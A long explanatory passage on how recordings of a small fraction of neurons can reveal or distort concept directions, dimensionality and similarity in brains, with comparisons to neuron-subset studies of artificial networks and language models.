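Neuroscientists routinely record about a hundred neurons from a circuit of millions and draw conclusions about the whole circuit. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, worked out when this is justified. Waiting for instruments that could record whole circuits would take another 100 to 200 years if the number of neurons researchers can record at once kept doubling every 7.4 years, as it had been.

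The theory is about activity averaged over many repetitions of a task. While a monkey reaches for a target, this average traces a curve through activation space. Gao and colleagues measured how many dimensions the activity occupies with the participation ratio,

$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i \mu_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$. $D$ is 1 if one component has all the variance, and equals the number of neurons if every component has the same variance. The within-class variances of 9, 1 and 1 in the three-neuron model give 121/83, or about 1.5.

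The curve can't bend arbitrarily fast. Activity takes some time $\tau$ to change appreciably, so a reach that lasts for a time $T$ has room for only about $T/\tau$ distinct patterns. In the same way, two reaches produce appreciably different activity only if their directions differ by more than some angle $\Delta$. The neural task complexity (NTC) combines these limits. For reaches in every direction on a flat surface, it is

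$$\text{NTC}=\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{T}{\tau}\cdot\frac{2\pi}{\Delta}=\frac{4T}{\tau\Delta}.$$

A task with more parameters gets one more ratio for each, and a different constant. Gao and colleagues proved that with $M$ recorded neurons

$$D\le\min\{M,\ \text{NTC}\}.$$

They applied this to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys that reached for eight targets, taking 600 ms per reach.

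| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 109 | 42 |
| Time for activity to change, $\tau$ | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Angle for activity to change, $\Delta$ | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| Neural task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimensionality | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The measured dimensionality is far below the number of neurons but fairly close to the task complexity, so the simplicity of the task and the smoothness of the activity are enough to explain most of why it is so low. If the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, even recording all 500 million or so neurons in motor cortex wouldn't raise monkey H's dimensionality above 10.5. That would take a more complicated task. As a check, the researchers discarded up to two-thirds of monkey H's neurons and half of monkey G's, and the dimensionality of stretches of the data hardly changed.

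A recording can have the right number of dimensions and still distort the shape of the activity. To study the shape, Gao and colleagues treated a recording of $M$ random neurons as a random projection, which measures $M$ random mixtures of all $N$ neurons. They defined the distortion of the distance between two activations as

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{M}}\cdot\frac{\text{distance in the recording}}{\text{distance in the full network}}-1.$$

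The square root compensates for the shorter distances that fewer neurons give. With three neurons we can calculate the distortion for every possible pair.

| Difference between two activations | Recording 1 and 2 | Recording 1 and 3 | Recording 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.22 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.22 | 0.22 | −1 |

Any two of the three neurons give the right distance when all three contribute equally, but if one neuron accounts for the whole difference, a recording without that neuron misses the difference completely.

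For random projections, mathematicians had already worked out how many measurements keep the worst distortion below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. Translated to recordings, a sufficient number of neurons is

$$M=\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}\left(c_1\log\text{NTC}+c_2\log N+c_3\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of task parameters, such as time and angle, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. In Gao and colleagues' analyses, the limit holds for at least 95% of random recordings. The size of the network matters little because it enters only through a logarithm. Going from a million neurons to a billion multiplies $\log N$ by 1.5. Precision is more expensive, since halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many neurons. For reaches in three dimensions, Gao and colleagues estimated a task complexity of about 25 and recommended recording at least 300 neurons for a distortion of 0.2.

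In theory, a recording can preserve the distances and angles between activity patterns, but it doesn't recover the entries of the unrecorded neurons. This is consistent with the earlier result that 41 of 4,096 neurons give a vector with a cosine of only 0.1 to the full one, because the other entries are missing. If two concept vectors are spread across many neurons and nearly perpendicular, we can estimate the cosine between them from $M$ random neurons with a typical error of about $1/\sqrt{M}$, which is 0.16 for 41 neurons and 0.03 for 1,000. We can therefore tell that two concepts are similar from far fewer neurons than we would need to recover either full vector.

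### When the theory fails

The theory assumes that activity is randomly oriented relative to the neurons' axes, so that many neurons take part in every pattern. To test this, Gao and colleagues treated each set of recorded neurons (109 and 42) as a whole network and took random subsets of it. The subsets preserved the shape of the activity about as well as the same number of random mixtures of the neurons' activity did. The number of neurons needed also grew with the logarithm of the length of the reach, as the formula predicts. In simulations with sparser activity, the logarithmic rule still held, but reaching a given precision took more neurons. The test supports the assumption for the recorded neurons, but it can't show that the millions of unrecorded neurons behave the same way.

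The theory also assumes that the unrecorded neurons are statistically similar to the recorded ones. This assumption fails if neurons in different places have different functions, or if a larger electrode array reaches into another region. Levina and colleagues describe a simulated sandpile in which activity spreads from site to site in avalanches. Random samples of sites roughly preserved the distribution of avalanche sizes, but a small window produced peaks that the full system didn't have. More data from the same window wouldn't remove them.

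Finally, the theory concerns averages over trials. A brain–computer interface has to work on a single attempt, when noise and changes in attention haven't averaged out. Gao and colleagues report preliminary results that the number of training trials needed for single-trial decoding grows with task complexity. Noise along the concept's own direction can also limit detection, no matter how many neurons we record. Three hundred neurons may be enough to map the average activity in a task but too few to read one trial reliably.

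### Weak components disappear first

Random projection also helps explain which parts of the activity a small recording loses. Suppose we show a network a set of photographs and compute the principal components of its activity. Each component gives every photograph a score. A dog component, for example, would give high scores to photographs of dogs. Kang and colleagues show that when we record too few neurons, the components mix, starting with the weak ones.

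The mathematics is simplest when one component has variance $\ell$ and all the others have variance 1. With $M$ recorded neurons, and with $P$ and $M$ both large, random matrix theory shows that the strong component survives only if

$$\ell>1+\sqrt{P/M}.$$

Below this threshold, the recovered scores are almost unrelated to the true ones. Above it, the squared cosine between the recovered scores and the true ones is

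$$\frac{1-q/(\ell-1)^2}{1+q/(\ell-1)},\qquad q=\frac{P}{M}.$$

The table gives the results for 200 photographs.

| Neurons recorded | Threshold for $\ell$ | Squared cosine if $\ell=3$ | Squared cosine if $\ell=11$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.2 | lost | 0.45 |
| 50 | 3.0 | lost | 0.69 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | 1.3 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

With 50 neurons, we would recover the stronger component fairly well but not detect the weaker one. In real networks, the variances usually fall off gradually, roughly as a power of the component's rank. Kang and colleagues' calculations for that case also show that the leading components are recovered and the rest mix together. Recording more neurons recovers more components, while showing more photographs makes much less difference to the leading ones.

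This mixing makes two systems look less alike than they are. Researchers often compare a brain region with an artificial network using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of similarities between inputs in one system matches the pattern in the other. A score of 1 means a complete match. Kang and colleagues simulated two systems with identical activity and found that the score fell well below 1 when they sampled few neurons from one of them.

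Recording only some neurons can change which of two models appears more similar to a brain, so a researcher who ranks models from a small recording could pick the wrong one. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain and two models, and measured similarity with canonical correlation analysis. Model 1 shared the brain's three strongest components, and model 2 shared the next three. Model 2 was more similar to the full brain. With 30 sampled neurons and 200 stimuli, model 1 appeared more similar because the components that model 2 shared were weaker and had mixed more with other components.

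Their correction first estimates how quickly the full network's variances fall off, assuming a power law. It then calculates how much mixing to expect from the number of recorded neurons, and searches for the original similarities that would produce the observed ones after mixing. In the simulations with identical systems, it brought the estimate close to 1 even with about 20 neurons. It recovers only the leading components, but these largely determine the similarity scores. The researchers also applied it to 20 of 103 recorded neurons from V2, the second visual area in monkeys, and it consistently raised the estimated similarity with artificial networks. This result shows how large the correction can be, but it can't confirm the corrected values because the true similarity in V2 is unknown.

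The results suggest that a low-variance concept, such as dogs in the three-neuron model, is harder to find without labels when few neurons are recorded. In a large network, a weak component could be clear in a full recording but undetectable in a small one. Labels help because the difference of means doesn't require the concept to stand out as a component.

Low-variance directions can be important. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) used language-model activations to predict the brain activity of people listening to speech. When the method chose directions for how well they predicted that activity, performance levelled off at a mean of 20 dimensions on a podcast dataset. Principal components, which are chosen for their variance, generally took hundreds of dimensions to predict as well.

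### Random neurons in artificial networks

Artificial networks allow a direct test, because a researcher can record every neuron and then use only some of them. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) did this with image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained linear probes on random subsets of neurons from the next-to-last layer to classify images from other collections. On CIFAR10, which has ten broad classes such as ships and frogs, a probe trained on 20% of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of ResNet50 came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe trained on all of them.

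Other tasks needed many more neurons. The table gives the share of neurons that the probe needed to reach 90% of the accuracy it had with the full layer.

| Images | Classes | ResNet50 (2,048 neurons) | VGG16 (4,096 neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 37 | 10% | 5% |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 50% | 20% |
| Flowers | 102 | 80% | 20% |

Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more neurons. That can't be the whole explanation, since the 37 breeds needed no more neurons than CIFAR10's ten classes. ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so the networks may have many neurons that distinguish them.

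Results varied little between random subsets, which suggests a distributed code. The redundancy also depended on the layer's width. In a version of ResNet50 with only eight neurons in this layer, the probe needed about 90% of them to get close to its full accuracy.

In these networks, random neurons gave significantly better accuracy than the same number of random mixtures, whereas in the monkey recordings the two were nearly equivalent. The neurons' own axes are apparently better than random ones for these tasks, so treating a recording from such a network as a random projection may underestimate the accuracy it allows.

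CKA predicted a subset's accuracy poorly. The similarity between a subset and the full layer rose quickly with the number of neurons and was about the same for every collection of images, while accuracy differed a lot between tasks. The lost accuracy was also mainly in a few classes, so a subset could have high average accuracy and still lose the concept a researcher wanted.

Language models show similar redundancy in their text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent whole texts for search and classification. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six text encoders on 26 tasks in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*. Removing up to half the entries at random lowered performance by less than 10%. They saw similar results when they shortened the embeddings that large language models use to predict the next token.

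How many entries can be dropped depends on the model. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that embeddings from large language models lost almost no classification performance when shortened to about 128 entries, less than 4% of their length. Embeddings from E5-large, an older and smaller encoder, lost about 13 points at 128 entries, even though that was 12.5% of their length. Both studies suggest that many concepts are distributed across the entries, but they measured performance on whole tasks, so a particular concept, such as refusal, might still depend on a few entries.

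### Choosing the neurons

A well-chosen subset of neurons can do much better than a random one. In *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of four mice that viewed natural images. They trained one network to turn the neural activity into a small map and another to turn the image into a matching map. They then removed neurons and compared the new neural map with the original. The most responsive 12% or so of neurons were enough to reach a structural similarity of 0.9, where 1 means identical. Random subsets had to be substantially larger to reach the same similarity.

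The score compares the output of a network trained on all the neurons with its own earlier output, so it mainly shows which neurons that network relies on. The result therefore doesn't mean that 12% of the neurons hold 90% of the information. Wang and colleagues didn't report how accurately the subsets identified the images.

Choosing neurons by how strongly they respond is also risky when looking for a particular concept. In the three-neuron model, neurons 2 and 3 vary most because they respond to brightness. Choosing them discards neuron 1, the best dog detector, and gives a squared discriminability of 0.56 for dogs, while a random pair gives 0.92 on average.

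Choosing neurons carefully has less advantage over picking them at random as the subset grows. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with 30 hidden neurons to classify artificial patterns. They then searched, without using labels, for the subset of neurons that best preserved the distinctions between activity patterns. Subsets of 8 or 12 neurons chosen this way were consistently more accurate than typical random ones. The gap narrowed at 15 and 18 neurons and had practically disappeared at 22.

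Mele and colleagues also tested networks with groups of similar neurons. When ten neurons formed two groups of exact copies, the method picked one from each group. In a trained network with approximate copies, it took four neurons to represent the two groups evenly. With 25 neurons in five groups, the number rose from 5 for exact copies to 15 for approximate ones. Neurons that look redundant may therefore still differ in ways that a small subset doesn't capture.

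The advantage can be very large for steering. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for a few neurons that would make a model perform a task, such as translating English words into French, without any examples in the prompt. For each neuron (an entry in the attention heads' outputs at the last token), they computed the difference of means between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none, and estimated how much adding it would favour the correct answer. They kept the neurons with the largest estimated effects, then repeatedly adjusted which neurons to change and by how much.

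Across 12 tasks and three models, changing 1 to 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of those considered, was usually enough. These small sets outperformed ordinary steering vectors, which change a whole activation, and often did as well as putting ten examples in the prompt. Sets spread over several layers worked clearly better than sets of the same size from a single layer.

We calculated earlier that changing 1% of the neurons by their natural amounts gives 1% of the full effect, but that assumed the concept was spread evenly across the neurons. Ernst and colleagues instead chose the neurons with the most influence and tuned the size of each change. The tuning was important because some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effects on translation in Llama 3.2 3B made the correct answer less likely when changed alone, and the best size of change for one neuron could depend on another neuron.

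All these methods need the full set of neurons before they can pick the best few. Anyone with a model's weights can use these methods to build a precise intervention or a monitor that takes little compute, but a neuroscientist can't select the best 0.1% of neurons in a brain region without measuring the rest.

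## Concept directions found in brain recordings

Neuroscientists can look for a concept direction only in the neurons their instruments reach. Electrodes record individual cells, but very few of them. Calcium imaging records far more cells, mostly in animals. Functional MRI covers the whole brain but cannot distinguish individual cells.

### What the instruments measure

An extracellular electrode measures the voltage in the fluid between cells. This voltage jumps briefly when a nearby neuron fires. Bayones and colleagues describe how software filters out slow changes in voltage, marks each jump above a threshold as a possible spike, and then sorts the spikes by cell. A neuron that stays silent during the session produces no spikes to sort, so the data contain no sign of it.

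In people, doctors decide where the electrodes go, often to find the source of epileptic seizures. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, analysed recordings averaging 42 neurons per session from the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and is essential for memory. About twenty years later, *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* reported 1,237 neurons from 28 sessions in the hippocampus and amygdala, or 44 per session. The medial temporal lobes hold roughly a billion neurons, so 44 is about one in 23 million.

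Other electrodes record somewhat more neurons in the cortex. A 2026 study of natural speech recorded 579 neurons in eight patients with 96-channel arrays, about 72 per patient, according to GeekWeek's *Naukowcy podsłuchali neurony mowy*. Neuropixels, a silicon probe that records from 384 sites at once, recorded about 51 neurons per session in another study, while sets of up to five tungsten electrodes recorded about five.

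The films of mouse V1 came from calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when calcium flows into them as they fire. The glow outlasts the spike, so the films show roughly how active a cell is rather than each spike. The Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* reports that researchers had filmed 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex by 2017. Stringer and colleagues later filmed 50,000, which is less than 0.1% of the about 70 million neurons in a mouse brain but a much larger share of those in the visual areas imaged.

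Functional MRI measures a blood-oxygen signal that changes over seconds and comes from blocks of tissue called voxels, each typically containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Suppose a voxel contained only our three neurons and its signal measured their total activity. A dog would raise the total by 2, while brightness and noise would give the total a variance of 16 + 3 = 19. The squared discriminability would be 2²/19, or about 0.21, compared with 1.56 for the best probe of the separate neurons.

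Some concepts are even harder to detect this way. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, point out that neighbouring neurons in the medial temporal lobe usually respond to unrelated things. If your sister and the Eiffel Tower each activate a few hundred scattered cells in a voxel, the voxel's total activity is about the same for both.

### Concept cells

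*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes neurons in the medial temporal lobe that respond to very different pictures of the same person, landmark or object. Researchers now call them concept cells. A cell that responds to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston may also respond to her written or spoken name. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a hippocampal neuron that fired 45% of its spikes during a session in response to a picture of Stonehenge.

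The concept such a cell seems to represent depends on which pictures the experimenters show. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played boxers in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. If the experimenters had not shown the picture of Lundgren, the cell would have seemed to represent only Mr. T.

A neuron that responds to one picture in a hundred must also respond to many things that the experimenters never showed. If each neuron were a "grandmother cell", devoted to just one of 20,000 familiar people or things, researchers would hardly ever find its picture. In the data that Waydo and colleagues used, the average session had 42 neurons and 88 pictures. Such a session would give 42 × 88/20,000, or 0.18, responsive neurons if they were grandmother cells, but the actual average was 7.9.

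Waydo and colleagues estimated how many. They defined sparseness, $a$, as the fraction of stimuli to which a neuron responds. A response meant at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared, and activity at least five standard deviations above the neuron's baseline. If a neuron responds to $r$ of $S$ pictures, and all values of $a$ were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

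$$p(a\mid r)\propto a^r(1-a)^{S-r}.$$

The mean of this distribution is $(r+1)/(S+2)$. For 88 pictures, a neuron with no responses gives an estimate of 1/90, or 1.1%, and a neuron with one response gives 2.2%. One neuron therefore can't show that the code is much sparser than 1%. But if dozens of neurons are tested with the same pictures and most respond to none of them, a lower value becomes more likely.

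The researchers therefore calculated the probability of each value of $a$ for each session, given the number of responsive neurons and the number of pictures that activated any of them. Across 1,425 neurons from 34 sessions in 11 patients, the mean estimate was 0.54%, or 1.2% with a threshold of three standard deviations. They concluded that the true value most likely lay between 0.2% and 1%. At 0.54%, a typical picture activates about five million neurons, and each neuron responds to 50–150 of the 10,000–30,000 objects that an adult can recognise.

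At a sparseness of 0.54%, the model predicts the number of pictures that activate a neuron fairly well (17.9, against 16.4 observed), but it predicts 15.9 responsive neurons per session, twice the observed number. Each responsive neuron responded to at least two pictures on average, instead of the predicted 1.3. The neurons probably differ in sparseness, whereas the model gives them all the same value.

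The estimate also depends on which pictures patients saw. The pictures were of celebrities, landmarks and family members, and familiar things may activate more of these neurons than unfamiliar ones do. This would make the code look less sparse than it is.

Missing the silent cells has the same effect. In the rat hippocampus, 120–140 neurons lie within reach of a tetrode, a bundle of four wires, but researchers usually identify only one to five of them. Suppose that for every neuron identified, 24 others nearby respond to none of the pictures. The average sparseness would then be 0.54%/25, or about 0.02%, and a typical picture would activate about 200,000 neurons instead of five million. This is an extreme case, because some of the missing neurons may fire too faintly for the software to separate. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* cautions that spike sorting tends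 to omit very sparse neurons, which makes absolute values of sparseness hard to interpret.

Some of the recorded neurons may have nothing to do with recognising objects, and including them makes the code look sparser than it is. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive neurons, their mean estimate rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. A recording can't show whether an unresponsive neuron represents something the patient didn't see or has another function. Waydo and colleagues still expected the upward biases to matter more, so they treated their estimate as an upper bound.

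The main problem in extracting a concept vector is that the recording may miss the concept altogether. If 0.54% of neurons respond to a given person, a random sample of 42 neurons has an 80% chance (0.9946⁴²) of including none of them. This matches the data well: about 81% of the pictures activated none of the recorded neurons. Recording about 550 neurons would bring the chance below 5%.

### Word meaning in single neurons

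Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, looked for word meaning in the left prefrontal cortex. They recorded 287 neurons in 13 patients who were awake for brain surgery, using tungsten electrodes in ten and Neuropixels in three. The patients heard an average of 131 eight-word sentences, and the researchers measured each neuron's firing from 100 to 500 milliseconds after the start of each word.

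The researchers used word embeddings to sort the words into nine groups, such as food, animals and actions. Forty-eight neurons (17%) fired differently for one group than for all other words. The researchers then trained a linear support vector machine on the firing rates of 43 of these neurons, using 60% of the sentences, and tested it on the rest. It assigned 36% of words to the right group, compared with 11% expected by chance. A decoder trained on the sentences with only nine neurons, from three of the patients, still reached 28% accuracy on a story about Elvis Presley.

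The neurons' responses depended on context as well as on the word. When patients heard the same words in random order, the neurons became less selective. Decoding accuracy was 26% for the words that were easiest to predict from the sentence so far and about chance (10%) for the hardest, so the decoder may have relied partly on the patient's expectation of the word. Katlowitz (2025) found information about the meaning of words, including upcoming ones, in the hippocampus of patients under anaesthesia, so decoding meaning doesn't show that a patient consciously understood the words.

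Recent work on the hippocampus suggests a much denser code than the one Waydo and colleagues estimated. In *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025) proposed that many neurons together represent a word's meaning, as in a language model. TecnoAndroid's *Cervello come ChatGPT* describes a study of this idea that recorded 356 neurons in ten epilepsy patients while they listened to podcast stories. On average, 37 neurons (about 10%) responded to each word, almost twenty times the 0.54% estimated for pictures.

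*Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) reports similar results from 498 neurons in 15 patients who heard 7,346 words over 47 minutes. Individual neurons responded to many unrelated words. The researchers sorted the responses into 13 groups, or modules, and compared the meanings of the words that most activated each one. These words were closer in meaning than expected by chance in only one module, and further apart than expected by chance in four.

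They also compared the distances between neural responses to words with the distances between the same words in the language model GPT-2. The match improved as they included more neurons. Simulated concept cells showed almost no match, however many were included. This is evidence against an explanation based on cells that each respond to a single concept, but cells that respond to several related concepts could still produce some match. The analysis of the modules is better evidence against cells of that second kind.

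The difference between words and pictures may explain part of the disagreement. The concept-cell experiments mostly used pictures of particular people and places, while podcasts consist largely of common words with many associations. But *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* also found a distributed code for five categories of picture, using 721 neurons from 24 patients. It measured how many neurons contributed to a decoder, which can overstate how many respond to the category. For example, the best dog probe uses all three of our neurons, though only two respond to dogs.

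The results also depend on the criterion for a response. A threshold of five standard deviations misses weak responses that a statistical test on thousands of words can detect. A lax threshold can be worse, because it counts chance variation as responses. If activity were normally distributed, a threshold of two standard deviations would count 2.3% of pictures as responses by chance, four times the estimated rate of real responses. Arruda and Quian Quiroga make a similar objection to a study that attributed some apparent concept cells to visual similarity, because the study used this threshold with only one trial per picture. The same neurons may respond strongly to a few things and weakly to many others, which would make both descriptions partly right.

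### Whether the direction changes with context

A concept vector from one situation is useful in another only if the concept still moves activity in the same direction. Yan and Hayden found that neurons' responses to words changed between stories in all 15 patients, though the words kept similar positions relative to one another. About a quarter of the neurons seemed unresponsive until the analysis let a neuron's response to meaning vary with the surrounding words.

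By contrast, *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* used two stories about the same person or place, and 97% of the neurons that initially responded to that person or place did so regardless of the story. SciTechDaily's *Rewriting the Rules* reports a study of more than 3,000 neurons in which patients answered questions such as "Bigger?" about pairs of pictures. Mostly separate neurons responded to the picture and to the question, so changing the question would leave the picture's direction unchanged.

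*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024) studied this kind of stability in patients learning a task that required them to infer a hidden rule. A representation is abstract if a direction that separates two values of a variable in some conditions also separates them in others. The dog pattern is abstract because a dog shifts activity by (1, 1, 0) in both bright and dark photographs. Of the four brain regions studied, only the hippocampus represented several of the task's variables abstractly at once, and only after patients had learned to make the inference.

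### Neurons that nobody recorded together

Jamali and colleagues found 48 selective neurons in 13 patients, on average fewer than four per patient. To get enough neurons for a decoder, they combined those from different patients into a pseudo-population, which treats the neurons as if they had all been recorded at once. For each word, it combines the responses of neurons in different patients.

Pooling doesn't change any neuron's average response, so the difference of means stays the same. But it removes the correlations between neurons' noise, because chance fluctuations in one session are unrelated to those in another. If we recorded our three neurons on different days, their covariances would all be zero. The best probe would appear to be (1, 0.2, 0), with a squared discriminability of 1.2 instead of 1.56. Neuron 3 would get no weight, because it helps only by indicating how much the brightness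 of the same photograph affected neuron 2's response.

In other cases, pooling makes the code look better than it is. Suppose we have only neurons 1 and 2 and no changes in brightness, but a doglike shadow adds shared noise with variance 1 to both. A dog raises the sum of their responses by 2. If we record the neurons together, the sum has a variance of 6, with 2 from independent noise and 4 from the shadow, so the squared discriminability is 4/6, or 0.67. If we record them separately and pool the recordings, each neuron still has a variance of 2, but the sum has a variance of only 4, so the squared discriminability rises to 1.

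Pooling neurons across patients also creates a combination that no single brain contains. A food neuron from one patient and an animal neuron from another can together distinguish the two categories, even if neither patient's recording could alone. The resulting vector shows that the information exists in the pooled neurons, but it can't be used to decode a new patient's brain activity.

### Selecting the responsive neurons

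Researchers often test every neuron for a response and analyse only those that pass. If none of the 287 neurons that Jamali and colleagues recorded had responded to meaning, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still have selected about 14 of them. A decoder can seem to work on neurons selected by chance if it is tested on the same words that were used to select them.

Jamali and colleagues apparently selected neurons using all the words, including those they later tested the decoder on. They estimated chance by shuffling the labels afterwards, which doesn't correct for this. However, they found similar accuracy when they sampled neurons at random from the whole recording, so the selection probably didn't create the result. It is safer to select neurons using only the training sentences and to repeat the selection for each new split.

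Selection also exaggerates how strongly neurons respond. Suppose many neurons have a true effect of 1, each measurement has normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and only neurons measured above 2 are kept. About 16% of the neurons are kept, and their average measured effect is 2.5. Their entries in a difference of means would be, on average, 2.5 times the true effect, and the excluded neurons would have no entries.

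The sparseness figures are distorted in a similar way. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that responsive neurons react to 1–3% of pictures, while Waydo and colleagues estimate 0.54% for all recorded neurons. A neuron has to respond to at least one picture to count as responsive, so with 88 pictures, the average for responsive neurons can't be lower than 1/88, or 1.1%, however sparse the code is.

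### Accuracy curves beyond the data

To estimate how many neurons a task needs, researchers train decoders on random subsets of the recorded neurons and plot accuracy against the number of neurons. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the curve flattens even when additional neurons keep adding information. Extending a flattening curve to larger populations can therefore underestimate the information they carry.

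Pooled neurons make the curve even harder to interpret. The table gives the accuracy of the best yes-or-no decoder when half the examples contain the concept. It uses the earlier example in which each neuron has a squared discriminability of 0.01 and shared noise along the concept's direction limits the total to 10.

| Neurons | Recorded together | Pooled from separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 69% |
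| 1,000 | 87% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 93% | over 99.9% |

With 10,000 neurons, the pooled data suggest nearly perfect decoding, although neurons in one brain could never exceed about 94%.

Small samples may also distort estimates of how many dimensions brain activity occupies. The Simons Foundation describes a 2016 analysis of 80 neurons in monkey visual cortex, in which subsets of the neurons gave much the same main dimensions as the full recording. The researchers used simulated networks to extend the result to larger populations. The statistician John Cunningham, who wasn't involved, worried that activity might look simple only because the samples were small.

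Recordings of 10,000 neurons in mice later suggested that about 1,000 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation driven by images. A recording of 80 neurons could not have shown this. The mice also saw thousands of natural scenes, far more varied than the usual laboratory stimuli, so the number of neurons wasn't the only difference. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, adds that activity can need many dimensions in a linear analysis and still lie on a simpler curved surface. The number of linear dimensions alone therefore doesn't show how complex the code is.

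Yan and Hayden's curve is safer evidence, because they use its rise within the recorded range to argue that the code is distributed. Extending the curve beyond that range would be riskier, because they recorded about 33 neurons per patient. A curve covering many more neurons has to combine patients, so it can't show how noise shared within one hippocampus would affect the result.

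## Combining partial recordings, and what they cannot recover

Pooling neurons from separate sessions leaves out the covariances between neurons recorded in different sessions, which are required to compute the best probe. Researchers can sometimes work out the missing covariances by assuming that the same few variables drive the neurons in every session. If that assumption holds, several small recordings can provide much of the information that a large one would.

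### A shared state

The usual model has a state $z$, a short list of numbers that changes over time. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of these numbers plus noise of its own:

$$x_t = C z_t + \text{noise},\qquad z_{t+1} = A z_t + \text{noise}.$$

Each row of the table $C$ holds one neuron's weights, and $A$ determines how the state changes from one moment to the next. A session that records the neurons $O$ gives information about only their rows of $C$, written $C_O$.

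The three-neuron model has this form. Its state is $z = (y, s)$, where $y$ is the presence of a dog and $s$ is the brightness. The rows of $C$ are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and its columns are the dog pattern and the brightness pattern.

Once we know $C$, we can estimate a concept vector in the shared space and map it back to every neuron. Let $d_O$ be the difference of means among the recorded neurons. We look for the shift in the state, $\delta$, that would explain it, and then calculate what that shift does to all the neurons:

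$$C_O\,\delta = d_O,\qquad d = C\,\delta.$$

Suppose we have dog labels only for a session with neurons 1 and 2, where the difference of means is (1, 1). Then $\delta_1 = 1$ and $\delta_1 + \delta_2 = 1$, so $\delta$ = (1, 0). Multiplying $\delta$ by all three rows of $C$ gives (1, 1, 0). The entry for neuron 3 is correct, although we never recorded that neuron while showing labelled photographs. If the labelled session had only neuron 2, we would know only that $\delta_1 + \delta_2 = 1$, which has infinitely many solutions.

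If every session has labels, we can compute the difference of means without a shared state, but a probe still needs the missing covariances.

The state also needs enough variables. A one-variable state fitted to unlabelled photographs would mostly follow brightness, and $C$ would be about (0, 1, 1). The closest match to the dog vector would then be (0, 0.5, 0.5), which leaves out the best dog detector and includes a neuron that doesn't respond to dogs.

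### What the recordings must have in common

We can replace $z$ with $Mz$ and $C$ with $CM^{-1}$, for any invertible table $M$, without changing the activity that the model predicts. This does no harm within a single fit, since $C\delta$ stays the same too. But if we fit two sessions separately, their states will usually be in different coordinates, and we need to find the $M$ that converts one into the other. Neurons that appear in both sessions, $J$, provide the equations:

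$$C_J^{(1)} = C_J^{(2)} M.$$

With $n$ state variables, $M$ has $n^2$ unknown entries and each shared neuron gives $n$ equations. We therefore need at least $n$ shared neurons whose rows are linearly independent.

In the smallest case, two pairs of neurons share one neuron. Fix the label, so that brightness is the only state variable, and record neurons 1 and 2 in one session and neurons 2 and 3 in another. The measured covariances are 0 and 4, and brightness accounts for 4 of neuron 2's variance of 5. With only one state variable, the covariance of neurons 1 and 3 must be

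$$\frac{\text{cov}(1,2)\times\text{cov}(2,3)}{\text{variance of neuron 2 due to the state}}=\frac{0\times4}{4}=0,$$

which is correct. We now have the whole within-class covariance and can compute the full discriminant, (1, 5/9, −4/9), without ever recording all three neurons together.

The shared neuron must respond to brightness to link the two sessions. If we record neurons 1 and 2 and then neurons 1 and 3, the same formula gives (0 × 0)/0, because neuron 1 doesn't respond to brightness. Brightness accounts for a variance of 4 in each of neurons 2 and 3, so their covariance could be 4 or −4. Choosing the wrong sign gives the probe (1, 5/9, 4/9), whose squared discriminability is 0.44 instead of 1.56.

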